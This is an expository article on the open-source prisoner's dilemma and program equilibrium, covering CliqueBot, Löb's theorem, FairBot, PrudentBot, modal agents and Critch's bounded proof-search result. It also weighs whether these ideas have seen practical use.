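# The open-source prisoner's dilemma and Löbian cooperation: have the results been used beyond theory?

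## The game, the programs and what would count as practical use

The open-source prisoner's dilemma is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other program's source code before cooperating or defecting. In standard game theory, defection is the rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. When the programs can read each other's code, mutual cooperation can be stable even in a single round, without an outside authority to punish defection. Game theorists and logicians have developed the idea since the 1980s. Their simplest programs compare the text of the two programs. Others simulate the opponent or search for a mathematical proof that it will cooperate. The proof-based method is called Löbian cooperation, after the logician Martin Löb. Most of this work consists of definitions and theorems, which don't establish whether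 anyone has used it in practice.

### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation. The mathematician Albert Tucker usually gets credit for the name, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, it first appeared in print in a 1957 work by Luce and Raiffa. Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In each cell below, Row's payoff comes first.

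| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Row does better by defecting in both cases, so defection strictly dominates cooperation, and the same holds for Column. Two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both cooperated.

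Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, considers dominance the strongest of three arguments for defection. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing only their own choice. Defection is also the cautious option, since it guarantees at least 1, while cooperation might yield 0.

All of this concerns a single round. If the players meet an uncertain number of times, cooperation can be an equilibrium, because each can punish a defection in later rounds. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, did very well this way in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Programs in a repeated game can therefore cooperate without reading each other's code, so repetition is an alternative explanation for any cooperation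 observed among real programs.

In 1966, Anatol Rapoport argued for cooperating even in one round. If both players are perfectly rational and in the same position, they will reach the same conclusion. The only possible outcomes are then 3 each and 1 each, and a rational player should prefer 3. But "rational" has no agreed definition here, and it is far from obvious that my choice can settle yours. Howard avoided that dispute by replacing the people with programs. This turned the vague condition "my opponent is like me" into an exact one, that my opponent's source code is the same as mine.

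### Submitting a program instead of a move

A computer can both execute a program as a set of instructions and treat it as a file, to copy or compare with other files. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, traces this observation to John von Neumann and builds his theory on it. In his example, two programmers can each open some private disk space to public use. Both do better if both share than if neither does, but each does best by using the other's space and keeping their own closed. Each submits a program to make this choice, and a computer runs the two programs together.

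The formal definition needs little more than this. Take a base game, the ordinary game that the programs will play, with payoff functions u₁ and u₂. Let Σ be the set of programs that the rules admit. For programs p and q in Σ, write run(p, q) for the action that p produces when its input is the source code of q. If player 1 submits p and player 2 submits q, player 1 receives

U₁(p, q) = u₁(run(p, q), run(q, p)),

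and U₂ has the same form. A pair (p\*, q\*) is a program equilibrium if

U₁(p\*, q\*) ≥ U₁(p, q\*) for every p in Σ, and U₂(p\*, q\*) ≥ U₂(p\*, q) for every q in Σ.

In words, neither player gains by replacing only their own program. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which the moves are programs. The notation here is close to that of *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), which restates Tennenholtz's definition for two players.

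This change undermines the dominance argument, which compares Row's actions while holding the opponent's action fixed. In the program game, Row can only hold the opponent's program fixed, and that program's action may depend on what Row submits.

### CliqueBot

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) gave the name CliqueBot to a program that cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. They chose the name because the program cooperates only within the clique of its own copies.

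If both players submit CliqueBot, each program finds that the two texts match and cooperates, so each player gets 3. If player 1 switches to any other program, player 2's CliqueBot finds a difference and defects, leaving player 1 with 1 for defecting or 0 for cooperating. No replacement can do better, because CliqueBot checks only whether the texts match, not what the other program does. Two CliqueBots therefore form a program equilibrium in which both cooperate.

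The table below compares CliqueBot with the two programs that ignore their input, which Barasz and colleagues call CooperateBot and DefectBot. The row player's payoff again comes first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **DefectBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If these are the only three programs, CliqueBot does at least as well as DefectBot against each of them and better against a copy of CliqueBot. It is also what Barasz and colleagues call unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates while its opponent defects. But it is not the best program in general. DefectBot would earn 5 against a program that cooperates only with DefectBot, while CliqueBot would earn 1. Howard pointed out in 1988 that whether a program is good depends on which other programs it plays.

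Howard described an imaginary tournament to show the advantage of self-recognition. Five copies of a program that always defects and five copies of a self-recogniser called MIRROR all play each other once. With the payoffs above, each defector gets 1 point from each of its nine matches, for a total of 9. Each MIRROR gets 3 points from each of the four other copies of itself and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 17. Howard's own payoffs rewarded mutual cooperation less, so each MIRROR scored 13 and each defector 9.

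A program can recognise itself by storing its text once and using it twice, a technique programmers call quining. It can't carry a complete copy of its own text for comparison, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Howard published a working 37-line example in BASIC. The first eighteen lines are instructions, the next eighteen hold those same instructions as data, and the last marks the end. On its first pass, the program checks the opponent's instructions against the stored lines. On its second, it puts the word DATA in front of each stored line and checks the result against the opponent's data lines. Any mismatch produces the verdict "Different Program". Tennenholtz avoided the need for quining by using a small programming language with a built-in way for a program to refer to its own source code.

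The same example shows the weakness of exact matching. Adding a space to one line of Howard's program, and changing the stored data to match, produces a second self-recogniser that behaves exactly like the original. Yet the two defect against each other and earn 1 apiece, only because their texts differ. Either player would earn 3 by switching to the other's version, but if both switch at once, the programs again fail to match. The players therefore need to agree on the exact text beforehand, down to the spacing, and the theory does not explain how they come to agree. Howard saw that the result would be a population of near-identical types that cooperate within a type and never across types. Barasz and colleagues compare it to a war between incompatible cliques.

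One repair is to give the program a list of acceptable opponents, but somebody has to draw up the list in advance. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that handles the prisoner's dilemma, so that programs that differ elsewhere could still recognise each other. Nakayama, an economist at Keio University, generalised Howard's construction to a "kinship-recognizing program" that accepts a whole class of similar programs. Later researchers mostly replaced text matching with programs that examine the opponent's behaviour, either by simulating the opponent or, like FairBot, by trying to prove that the opponent will cooperate.

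### Who thought of it

Several people arrived at the self-recognising program, at least two of them independently. Howard credits the game theorist Ken Binmore with suggesting the study of players who have their Gödel numbers (integers that encode a program's whole text) written on their foreheads. Binmore himself, as Barasz and colleagues point out, dismissed cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational. R. P. McAfee of the University of Western Ontario had established both the self-recognising program and its application to the prisoner's dilemma in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard learned of this just before his own article went to press and added a note saying so. In 1998 the economist Ariel Rubinstein presented the construction in a book on bounded rationality and pointed out that it extends to other two-player games.

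Tennenholtz coined the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 and gave a theorem for games with any finite number of players. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further.

### What the folk theorem allows

Tennenholtz's theorem is a folk theorem. Game theorists use that name for results showing that a great many outcomes of repeated games can be equilibria. The theorem relies on each player's threat point, which is the most that player can secure when everyone else tries to minimize that player's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma the threat point is 1, because a player whose opponent defects can get only 1 or 0. Tennenholtz's theorem shows that program equilibria can produce exactly the payoffs that the players could reach by some choice of strategies, including random ones, and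 that give every player at least their threat point.

The proof extends CliqueBot. Every player is meant to submit the same text, which assigns each player a part in the intended outcome and lists a punishment for each possible deviator. If all the texts match, everyone plays their part. If one player's text differs, the others carry out the punishment listed for that player, whose payoff then cannot exceed the threat point. The punishment comes in the same round, not in later rounds as in a repeated game, because the programs detect the deviation before anyone has moved.

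Programs can support mutual cooperation in this way, but they can also support some rather unequal bargains. Suppose the shared text tells Row always to cooperate and Column to cooperate half the time. Row then averages 1.5 and Column averages 4. If either player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the deviator gets at most 1. The arrangement is therefore a program equilibrium, even though Column takes most of the gains.

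Mutual defection is also an equilibrium outcome. No program earns more than 1 against DefectBot, so two DefectBots are in equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues show more generally that any equilibrium of the base game in which players do not randomise remains an equilibrium when the players submit programs instead. Open source code therefore makes cooperation possible, but the theory does not predict it. This complicates testing the theory by observation. Programs that read each other and still defect do not contradict the theorem, and if they cooperate, a further explanation is needed of how they settled on that equilibrium.

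### Three assumptions

The results rest on conditions that hold by stipulation in the mathematics and may well fail elsewhere.

Each program must receive its opponent's full code, which Duclaux and colleagues call a strong assumption in practice. They give the example of a deployed AI model that others can query but whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stay private. Against such a model, CliqueBot would have no code to compare with its own.

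The program a player shows must also be the program that runs. Tennenholtz's setting guarantees this because the players hand their programs to a shared computer, which both reads and executes them. Two companies running software on their own machines have no such guarantee. One could publish CliqueBot, run DefectBot and collect 5. Howard compares his program to the "green-beard effect" in evolutionary biology, in which a gene gives its carriers a conspicuous label and a tendency to help others who bear it. A mutant with the label but not the helpfulness can exploit the rest. Howard considered his own model safe from such mutants because the label is the gene itself. That is true as long as nobody can show one program and run another, so practical use depends heavily on methods for checking what code a machine is running, such as smart contracts and attested hardware.

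Finally, the programs must halt. If each begins by simulating the other, the simulated opponent starts its own simulation, and neither program ever reaches a decision. Howard proposed limiting the running time or the number of program steps. Tennenholtz's language has no loops, so every program in it stops. Duclaux and colleagues assume a set of programs in which each halts when given any other as input. CliqueBot halts because comparing two finite texts takes a finite time, but programs that reason about behaviour must be designed to halt.

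### Four questions about use

"Practical use" could mean anything from a program that someone ran once to a market that couldn't function without the theory. Four questions distinguish these kinds of use.

Such a program counts as having been run only if it has received another program's source code and used it to choose an action in a game. Runnable code has existed since the start of the published literature, which includes Howard's BASIC listing, but that listing only reports whether two programs are the same, and his tournament was imaginary.

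One test of practical use is whether cooperation holds among agents that the theorists did not write. In the proofs, the theorist picks both programs. CliqueBot, for example, does well because both players are assumed to have submitted the same text. Learning algorithms, language models and people competing for a prize may write different programs, and the theory doesn't guarantee that those programs will cooperate with each other. The evidence also has to rule out the ordinary explanation for cooperation, that the players expect to meet again.

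A system counts as a practical use only if one party's program behaves differently depending on the content of the other's, and cooperation fails, or at least weakens, without access to that content. Publishing source code is common but is not enough to meet this test.

If a working system resembles the theory, that is only weak evidence that its designers took the idea from this literature, because people readily reach the idea on their own. Conditional commitments are much older than program equilibrium. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a paper on commitment devices, gives two everyday examples. In a legal contract, each side undertakes to honour the agreement on condition that the other does. Retailers also promise to match any competitor's price, which can make the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller. Economists were analysing price-matching in 1986, eighteen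 years before Tennenholtz's paper. McAfee and Howard found the same program within four years of each other, without any contact that Howard knew of. A citation in a design document, or a designer's own account of where the idea came from, would be much better evidence than a resemblance.

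## Cooperation by proof: Löb's theorem, FairBot and PrudentBot

CliqueBot's exact text matching is too strict, and two programs that simulate each other may never halt. A program can avoid both problems by looking for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev described such a program on the web forum LessWrong in 2010. Barasz and colleagues built a general theory around it in April 2013, at a Berkeley workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization.

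### Peano arithmetic and the provability box

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It can express facts about programs because every program's text can be encoded as a number, called its Gödel number. The notation X(Y) stands for the statement that program X cooperates when it reads the source code of Y. This is a statement of arithmetic, so PA may be able to prove or refute it.

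PA can express facts about its own proofs too. Write □A for the statement "PA proves A". The logic of this box is called provability logic, or GL after Gödel and Löb, and three rules about the box are enough for what follows:

- If PA proves A, then PA also proves □A.
- PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). If an implication and its premise are both provable, so is its conclusion.
- PA proves □A → □□A. If A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

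The list leaves out □A → A, "if A is provable, then A is true". Logicians generally take PA to be sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. If it is sound, □A → A is true for every A, but PA can't prove it for every A. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A, a result now called Löb's theorem.

The proof uses a self-referring sentence. Just as quining lets a program use its own text, a result called the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L for which PA proves L ↔ (□L → A). Roughly, L reads "if this sentence is provable, then A". Suppose that PA proves □A → A. Then PA also proves each of these lines:

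1. L → (□L → A), from the choice of L.
2. □L → (□□L → □A), by applying the box rules to line 1.
3. □L → □□L, which is one of the box rules.
4. □L → □A, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □L → A, from line 4 and the supposition that □A → A.
6. L, because L is equivalent to line 5.
7. □L, because PA has just proved L.
8. A, from lines 5 and 7.

Löb's theorem implies that PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. The statement ¬□⊥ then means that PA is consistent, and it is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If PA proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥. Logicians can instead add consistency as an axiom. PA+1 is PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

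### FairBot

FairBot cooperates with an opponent X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise it defects. In symbols, with FB for FairBot:

FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

This FairBot is an idealisation because it can consider proofs of any length, while a program that runs would need a limit.

When FairBot plays a copy of itself, each waits for a proof that the other will cooperate. It looks as though they could equally well both cooperate or both defect. Löb's theorem settles the matter:

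1. Let A be the statement FB(FB), that FairBot cooperates with itself.
2. Putting FairBot in place of X in the definition gives A ↔ □A.
3. PA can read this off FairBot's source code, so PA proves □A → A.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A.

So the proof that FairBot looks for exists, and FairBot cooperates. A sentence equivalent to its own provability is called a Henkin sentence, after the logician Leon Henkin, who had asked whether such sentences are provable. Löb proved in a 1955 paper that they are.

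Two FairBots cooperate rather than defect because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects only when no such proof exists. As Barasz and colleagues explained when they announced the preprint, a short proof that one FairBot cooperates leads to a short proof that the other does. The same reasoning doesn't work for defection. To prove that FairBot defects, PA would have to prove that some statement has no proof. Because an inconsistent system proves every statement, PA would then be proving its own consistency, which it can't do.

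The argument so far relies on the two programs being the same, but cooperation doesn't. Take two differently written versions, FB₁ and FB₂. Let A be the statement that FB₁ cooperates with FB₂, and B the statement that FB₂ cooperates with FB₁. PA then proves the following:

1. □B → A and □A → B, from the two definitions.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), by combining them.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both statements contains a proof of each.
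4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

So FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) contrast this with the first two self-recognising programs, Howard's in BASIC and McAfee's as a formula of recursion theory. Howard's program would have defected against McAfee's, but a FairBot in BASIC would cooperate with a FairBot in McAfee's formalism. The players don't have to agree on a text in advance, although both still have to choose programs that cooperate when they find a proof that the other will cooperate.

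FairBot is also unexploitable. It cooperates with X only if PA has proved that X cooperates with FairBot, and if PA is sound, X does cooperate. This makes two FairBots a program equilibrium. With the payoffs used earlier, an opponent can earn 5 only by defecting while FairBot cooperates. That never happens, so no opponent can earn more than the 3 that another FairBot earns.

This safety depends entirely on the soundness of the proof system. Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot built on PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent would still cooperate with a FairBot that uses PA+1. But it would also cooperate with a program whose rule is "cooperate if PA is inconsistent", because it can prove from its false axiom that this program cooperates. Since PA is consistent, the program always defects, and the FairBot gets 0.

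### PrudentBot and the need for a stronger system

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, since PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates. It earns 3, when defecting would have earned 5. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious fault. They argue that the world isn't neatly divided into agents and everything else, and that almost anything that ignores your choice can be treated as a CooperateBot in some prisoner's dilemma. Their example, which they call facetious, is a person with a cold. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, with a small chance of a wider outbreak, but it doesn't. Nobody concludes that the host should cooperate in return by infecting friends. If you care about the other party's welfare, your payoffs change, and the game may no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

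Their improved agent is PrudentBot, or PB. It cooperates with X when X passes both a cooperation test and a DefectBot test:

- Cooperation test: PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- DefectBot test: PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 proves a statement exactly when PA proves that the statement follows from PA's consistency. The whole definition therefore fits into one formula:

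PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)).

The cooperation test makes PrudentBot unexploitable for the same reason that FairBot is. The DefectBot test excludes programs that would cooperate with anybody. CooperateBot fails this test because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and collects 5.

The DefectBot test uses PA+1 because PA is too weak to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so FairBot would cooperate only if PA were inconsistent (FB(DB) ↔ □⊥). Proving that FairBot defects is therefore equivalent to proving that PA is consistent. PA can't prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has it as an axiom. If both of PrudentBot's tests used PA, PrudentBot would defect against FairBot and, for the same reason, against its own copies.

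When the DefectBot test uses PA+1, FairBot passes it, and PA can verify this. PrudentBot's choice against FairBot then depends only on the cooperation test, so PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB). FairBot's definition gives FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB). These statements have the same form as those for two differently written FairBots, so Löb's theorem again yields mutual cooperation. PrudentBot also passes the DefectBot test, so PB(PB) ↔ □PB(PB), which is another Henkin sentence.

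The resulting payoffs are these, with the row player's first:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **DefectBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Against these four opponents, PrudentBot never does worse than FairBot, and it does better against CooperateBot. It doesn't dominate FairBot in general, although Arbital's *Modal combat*, an encyclopedia article on these games, states that it does. One counterexample is an agent that cooperates with X when PA proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot. PA proves this about FairBot, so FairBot and the agent both cooperate and FairBot gets 3 points. PA doesn't prove it about PrudentBot, which gets 1 point.

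Barasz and colleagues proved that an agent that reasons only about what is provable must consider how its opponent plays against somebody else if it is to cooperate with FairBot and still exploit CooperateBot. PrudentBot's DefectBot test does this, though it looks a little arbitrary because the opponent's treatment of DefectBot has no direct bearing on PrudentBot's own game. Suppose that an agent considers only how the opponent acts towards it. CooperateBot provably cooperates with it. If the agent provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it too. The agent then has the same information about both opponents and must treat them alike, so it cannot exploit CooperateBot while cooperating with FairBot.

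Commenters on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a forum post about a different route to such proofs, have tried to improve PrudentBot's definition. One argued that PrudentBot should check whether the opponent would defect against PrudentBot itself if PrudentBot defected. The post's author proposed such a definition, then found that it failed because it needed a consistency assumption that wasn't available inside PrudentBot's reasoning about FairBot. The original definition supplies that assumption by using PA+1.

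### Working out a match level by level

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, which are idealised programs whose action is fixed by a formula of provability logic about the opponent. The formula may mention how the opponent acts towards the agent itself or towards simpler modal agents, but only inside a box. FairBot has rank 0 because it refers to no simpler agents, and PrudentBot has rank 1 because it refers to DefectBot. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because a modal agent treats any two opponents alike if PA proves that they behave identically.

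For modal agents, one can find the outcome of a match without finding any proofs. The method uses a Kripke model, here a sequence of levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each statement is true or false at each level, and □A is true at level n exactly when A is true at every level below n.

Level 0 has no levels below it, so every boxed statement is true there, even □⊥. It represents an imaginary situation in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At level 1, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false at level 0, so PA is consistent there, but PA+1 isn't. At each further level, one more system is consistent. If the usual view of PA is right, all of these systems are consistent in reality, so an agent's actual action is the one that holds at every level from some point upwards.

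Take FairBot against DefectBot. DefectBot defects at every level. FairBot cooperates at a level if DefectBot cooperates at all lower ones.

- Level 0: there are no lower levels, so FairBot cooperates.
- Level 1: DefectBot defects at level 0, so FairBot defects.
- Level 2 and above: level 0 is still among the lower levels, so FairBot keeps defecting.

FairBot defects from level 1 onward. When PrudentBot plays CooperateBot, the cooperation test always succeeds because CooperateBot always cooperates. The DefectBot test requires ¬□⊥ → ¬CB(DB) to be true at every lower level, where CB is CooperateBot.

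- Level 0: there are no lower levels, so the test succeeds and PrudentBot cooperates.
- Level 1: the only lower level is 0. There □⊥ is true, so the implication has a false premise and counts as true. PrudentBot cooperates again.
- Level 2: at level 1, □⊥ is false, so the premise is true. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so the conclusion is false. The test fails and PrudentBot defects.
- Level 3 and above: the failure at level 1 remains among the lower levels, so PrudentBot keeps defecting.

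The table gives the action of the first-named program in these two matches and in two that end in cooperation.

| Level | FairBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot against CooperateBot | FairBot against FairBot | PrudentBot against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| 1 | defect | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| 2 | defect | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
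| 3 and above | defect | defect | cooperate | cooperate |

Two FairBots cooperate at level 0 because there are no lower levels, and they cooperate at every later level because neither has defected at a lower one. The model also shows why PrudentBot uses PA+1. FairBot cooperates even with DefectBot at level 0, but PrudentBot's DefectBot test disregards that level because the test's premise, ¬□⊥, is false there. If the test used plain PA, FairBot would fail it because of its cooperation at level 0, and PrudentBot would defect against FairBot from level 1 onwards.

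Every match between modal agents settles like this. A boxed statement □A can change only once as the level rises, from true to false, because if A fails at one level, □A is false at every higher level. A modal agent's formula combines finitely many boxed statements, so its action can change only finitely many times. *Modal Combat for arbitrary games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives this argument and extends the agents to games other than the prisoner's dilemma.

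### The outcome calculator

Two of the paper's authors, Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff, wrote a Haskell program that finds the outcome of a match between two modal agents by this kind of calculation. The group used it to check its results and to find new agents. Before they had the program, they recall, their best candidate was Masquerade, an agent that did nearly everything they wanted but didn't cooperate with the original FairBot. They found a better one, PrudentBot, only after they had the program.

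The calculator was useful in research, but it doesn't play open-source games itself. It takes a pair of formulas and works out what two idealised agents would do. LaVictoire and colleagues call those agents computationally intractable and let them consult an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether a statement is provable. The calculator is quick because, unlike the agents, it doesn't have to examine arbitrary programs. To play against ordinary source code, someone would first need a formula that correctly describes what that code does, and the calculator doesn't supply one.

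The paper answers "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents would now cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. It claims to show that such cooperation is possible, but not that it is practical. It names the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as the most artificial part of the set-up, followed by the computing time that even a version with limited proofs might need.

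### Why no modal agent is the best one

No program is best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. Barasz and colleagues asked whether restricting the contest to modal agents would help, and found three obstacles.

TrollBot is a modal agent that cooperates with X when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot meets this condition, so TrollBot cooperates with it. An unexploitable agent can never meet it, because cooperating with DefectBot would mean being exploited. More generally, whenever two modal agents act differently against some modal opponent, a third modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. No modal agent can therefore do at least as well as every other against all opponents.

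Imitation causes a different difficulty. JustBot cooperates with X when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same condition, so the two always act alike. Unlike FairBot, however, JustBot can be exploited. A program that cooperates only when its opponent's text is FairBot's will earn 5 against JustBot. The best replies to FairBot and JustBot are therefore different, and no modal agent can give both, because modal agents respond only to behaviour.

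The last obstacle is opponents that are slow to reveal what they will do. WaitFairBot is a family of agents, one for each number K. Up to level K, the agent acts like DefectBot. From level K+1, it cooperates if its opponent has cooperated at every lower level from K upwards. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot settles on defecting against it at some level. If K is larger than that level, the modal agent is already defecting at level K, so WaitFairBot defects against it for good. A FairBot that searched for proofs in a strong enough system would wait long enough to cooperate with this WaitFairBot, but it would still fail to cooperate with some WaitFairBot with a larger K.

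An agent might get around this by cooperating whenever it can't tell what its opponent will do. In the discussion of the preprint, LaVictoire replied that this would reward programs for making themselves unreadable and then defecting. Another participant objected that the opposite policy means defecting against anyone sufficiently smarter than you. LaVictoire argued that a sophisticated program can still make its response to one particular opponent easy to prove, and that only programs that refuse to do so lose out. His answer requires programmers to write code that others can reason about, which the theorems assume.

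Barasz and colleagues still thought PrudentBot good enough for the modal agents one might expect to meet, since a TrollBot or a JustBot is unlikely to arise naturally. They left open whether this judgement about which programs people will write could be made precise, and they hadn't ruled out a useful definition of optimality. A later commenter on Arbital's article concluded that the evidence was against there being one.

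Outside the standard prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation between PrudentBots can be a poor result. *Modal Combat for arbitrary games* considers a version in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 10 while the cooperator gets nothing. Two PrudentBots are still in equilibrium with 2 each, but the players would average 5 each if chance decided who exploits whom. They can arrange this without communicating by choosing at random among suitably matched modal agents, and the post proves that some arrangement of this kind is an equilibrium. But in any equilibrium where a player averages more than 2, that player must choose among agents of unlimited rank. With the payoffs in the tables above, random exploitation would not improve on mutual cooperation, because exploiter and victim together get 5, less than the 6 that two cooperators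 share.

### Is there only one FairBot?

Different authors have arrived at FairBot through different definitions. The forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that Slepnev's original definition, written in symbols, looks different from the one in the 2014 paper but is equivalent to it. A cooperation condition due to James Payor also looked different but turned out to be equivalent. The post therefore raises the question of whether FairBot might be the only rank-0 modal agent that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself.

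A commenter who had worked on the question with the AI model Claude replied that this is true only of the simplest formulas. Write Q for "my opponent cooperates with me". If no box appears inside another box, every unexploitable rank-0 agent is equivalent to one of these four:

- ⊥, which is DefectBot.
- □⊥, which cooperates only if PA is inconsistent.
- □Q ∧ ¬□⊥, which is FairBot with the added condition that PA is consistent.
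- □Q, which is FairBot.

Of these, only FairBot cooperates with itself. The agent □Q ∧ ¬□⊥ shows that adding even a true condition can prevent this. The condition ¬□⊥ makes both copies defect at level 0, and they defect at every later level because each cooperates only if the other has cooperated at all earlier levels.

Nested boxes give further agents. The simplest cooperates when □□Q is true, that is, when PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. It cooperates with itself by Löb's theorem, and it is unexploitable because PA is sound, so □□Q implies □Q, which implies Q. PrudentBot nevertheless defects against this agent, although it cooperates with FairBot. The level method confirms the commenter's claim. Against DefectBot, the □□Q agent cooperates at levels 0 and 1 and defects only from level 2. PrudentBot's DefectBot test disregards only level 0, so the agent fails it by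 cooperating at level 1.

Both agents defect against DefectBot, but proving this takes PA+1 for FairBot and PA+2 for the □□Q agent. A PrudentBot that used PA+2 for its DefectBot test would cooperate with both. Barasz and colleagues noted in 2014 that using a stronger system for this test lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it less safe. So proof-based programs can cooperate without identical source code, but two that are each safe and willing to cooperate can still defect against each other because one can't prove enough about the other.

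## Bounded proof search and machine-checked results

To run on a real machine, a program like FairBot needs a limit on the length of the proofs it searches. Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof of mutual cooperation exists but doesn't give its length, and if the shortest proof exceeds the limit, both programs defect. Andrew Critch, then a researcher at MIRI, showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that the programs still cooperate when the limit is large enough. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a later version of the work in 2019.

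### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Later authors call Critch's program DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot(k) checks every text of up to k characters, where k is its budget, and cooperates if one of them is a valid proof that the opponent cooperates with DupocBot(k). Otherwise it defects. Critch counts characters instead of lines because a three-line proof is of little use if one line is too long for any computer to store.

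Most people wrongly expect two copies of DupocBot to defect. Each copy seems to be waiting for the other, so people expect both searches to reach the limit without finding a proof. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none at first gave the right answer with a valid argument. At later talks to a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, about 95% predicted defection, even after discussing the question in small groups.

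In fact the two copies cooperate once k is large enough. Write □[n] A for "A has a proof of at most n characters". Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Critch's theorem is then:

If the proof system proves □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k) for all k, then there is a number K such that the system proves p(k) for all k > K.

How fast f has to grow depends on how long the system's proofs about its own proofs are. If a statement has a proof of n characters, the system can also prove that such a proof exists, and Critch writes E(n) for a bound on the length of this second proof. His condition is that f(k) eventually exceeds any constant multiple of E(C log k), for any constant C. He expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical theorem-provers, so f would only have to outgrow every constant multiple of log k, which is a very weak requirement.

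Let p(k) be the statement that DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, DupocBot(k) finds one and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. The theorem's assumption therefore holds with f(k) = k. Since k outgrows every multiple of log k, DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy for every k above some threshold.

The logarithm appears because one general argument covers all large budgets, and applying it to a particular budget only requires writing that budget down. A budget of one million, for example, takes seven digits. A much larger space for proofs therefore adds only a few characters to the proof that DupocBot needs.

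The proof of the theorem follows Löb's, but keeps track of lengths. Choose a function g that outgrows log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays far below f(k). Then construct a self-referring sentence ψ(k) that is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". For large k the argument runs:

1. Suppose that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters.
2. The system can prove that fact in at most E(g(k)) characters.
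3. Together with the definition of ψ(k), these two proofs yield a proof of p(k) that is shorter than f(k).
4. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) is then true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k). But that is what ψ(k) states, so the system has now proved ψ(k), with one argument for all large k.
6. The proof for any particular k adds only about log k characters to that argument, so it fits within g(k). The supposition in step 1 is therefore true, and p(k) follows.

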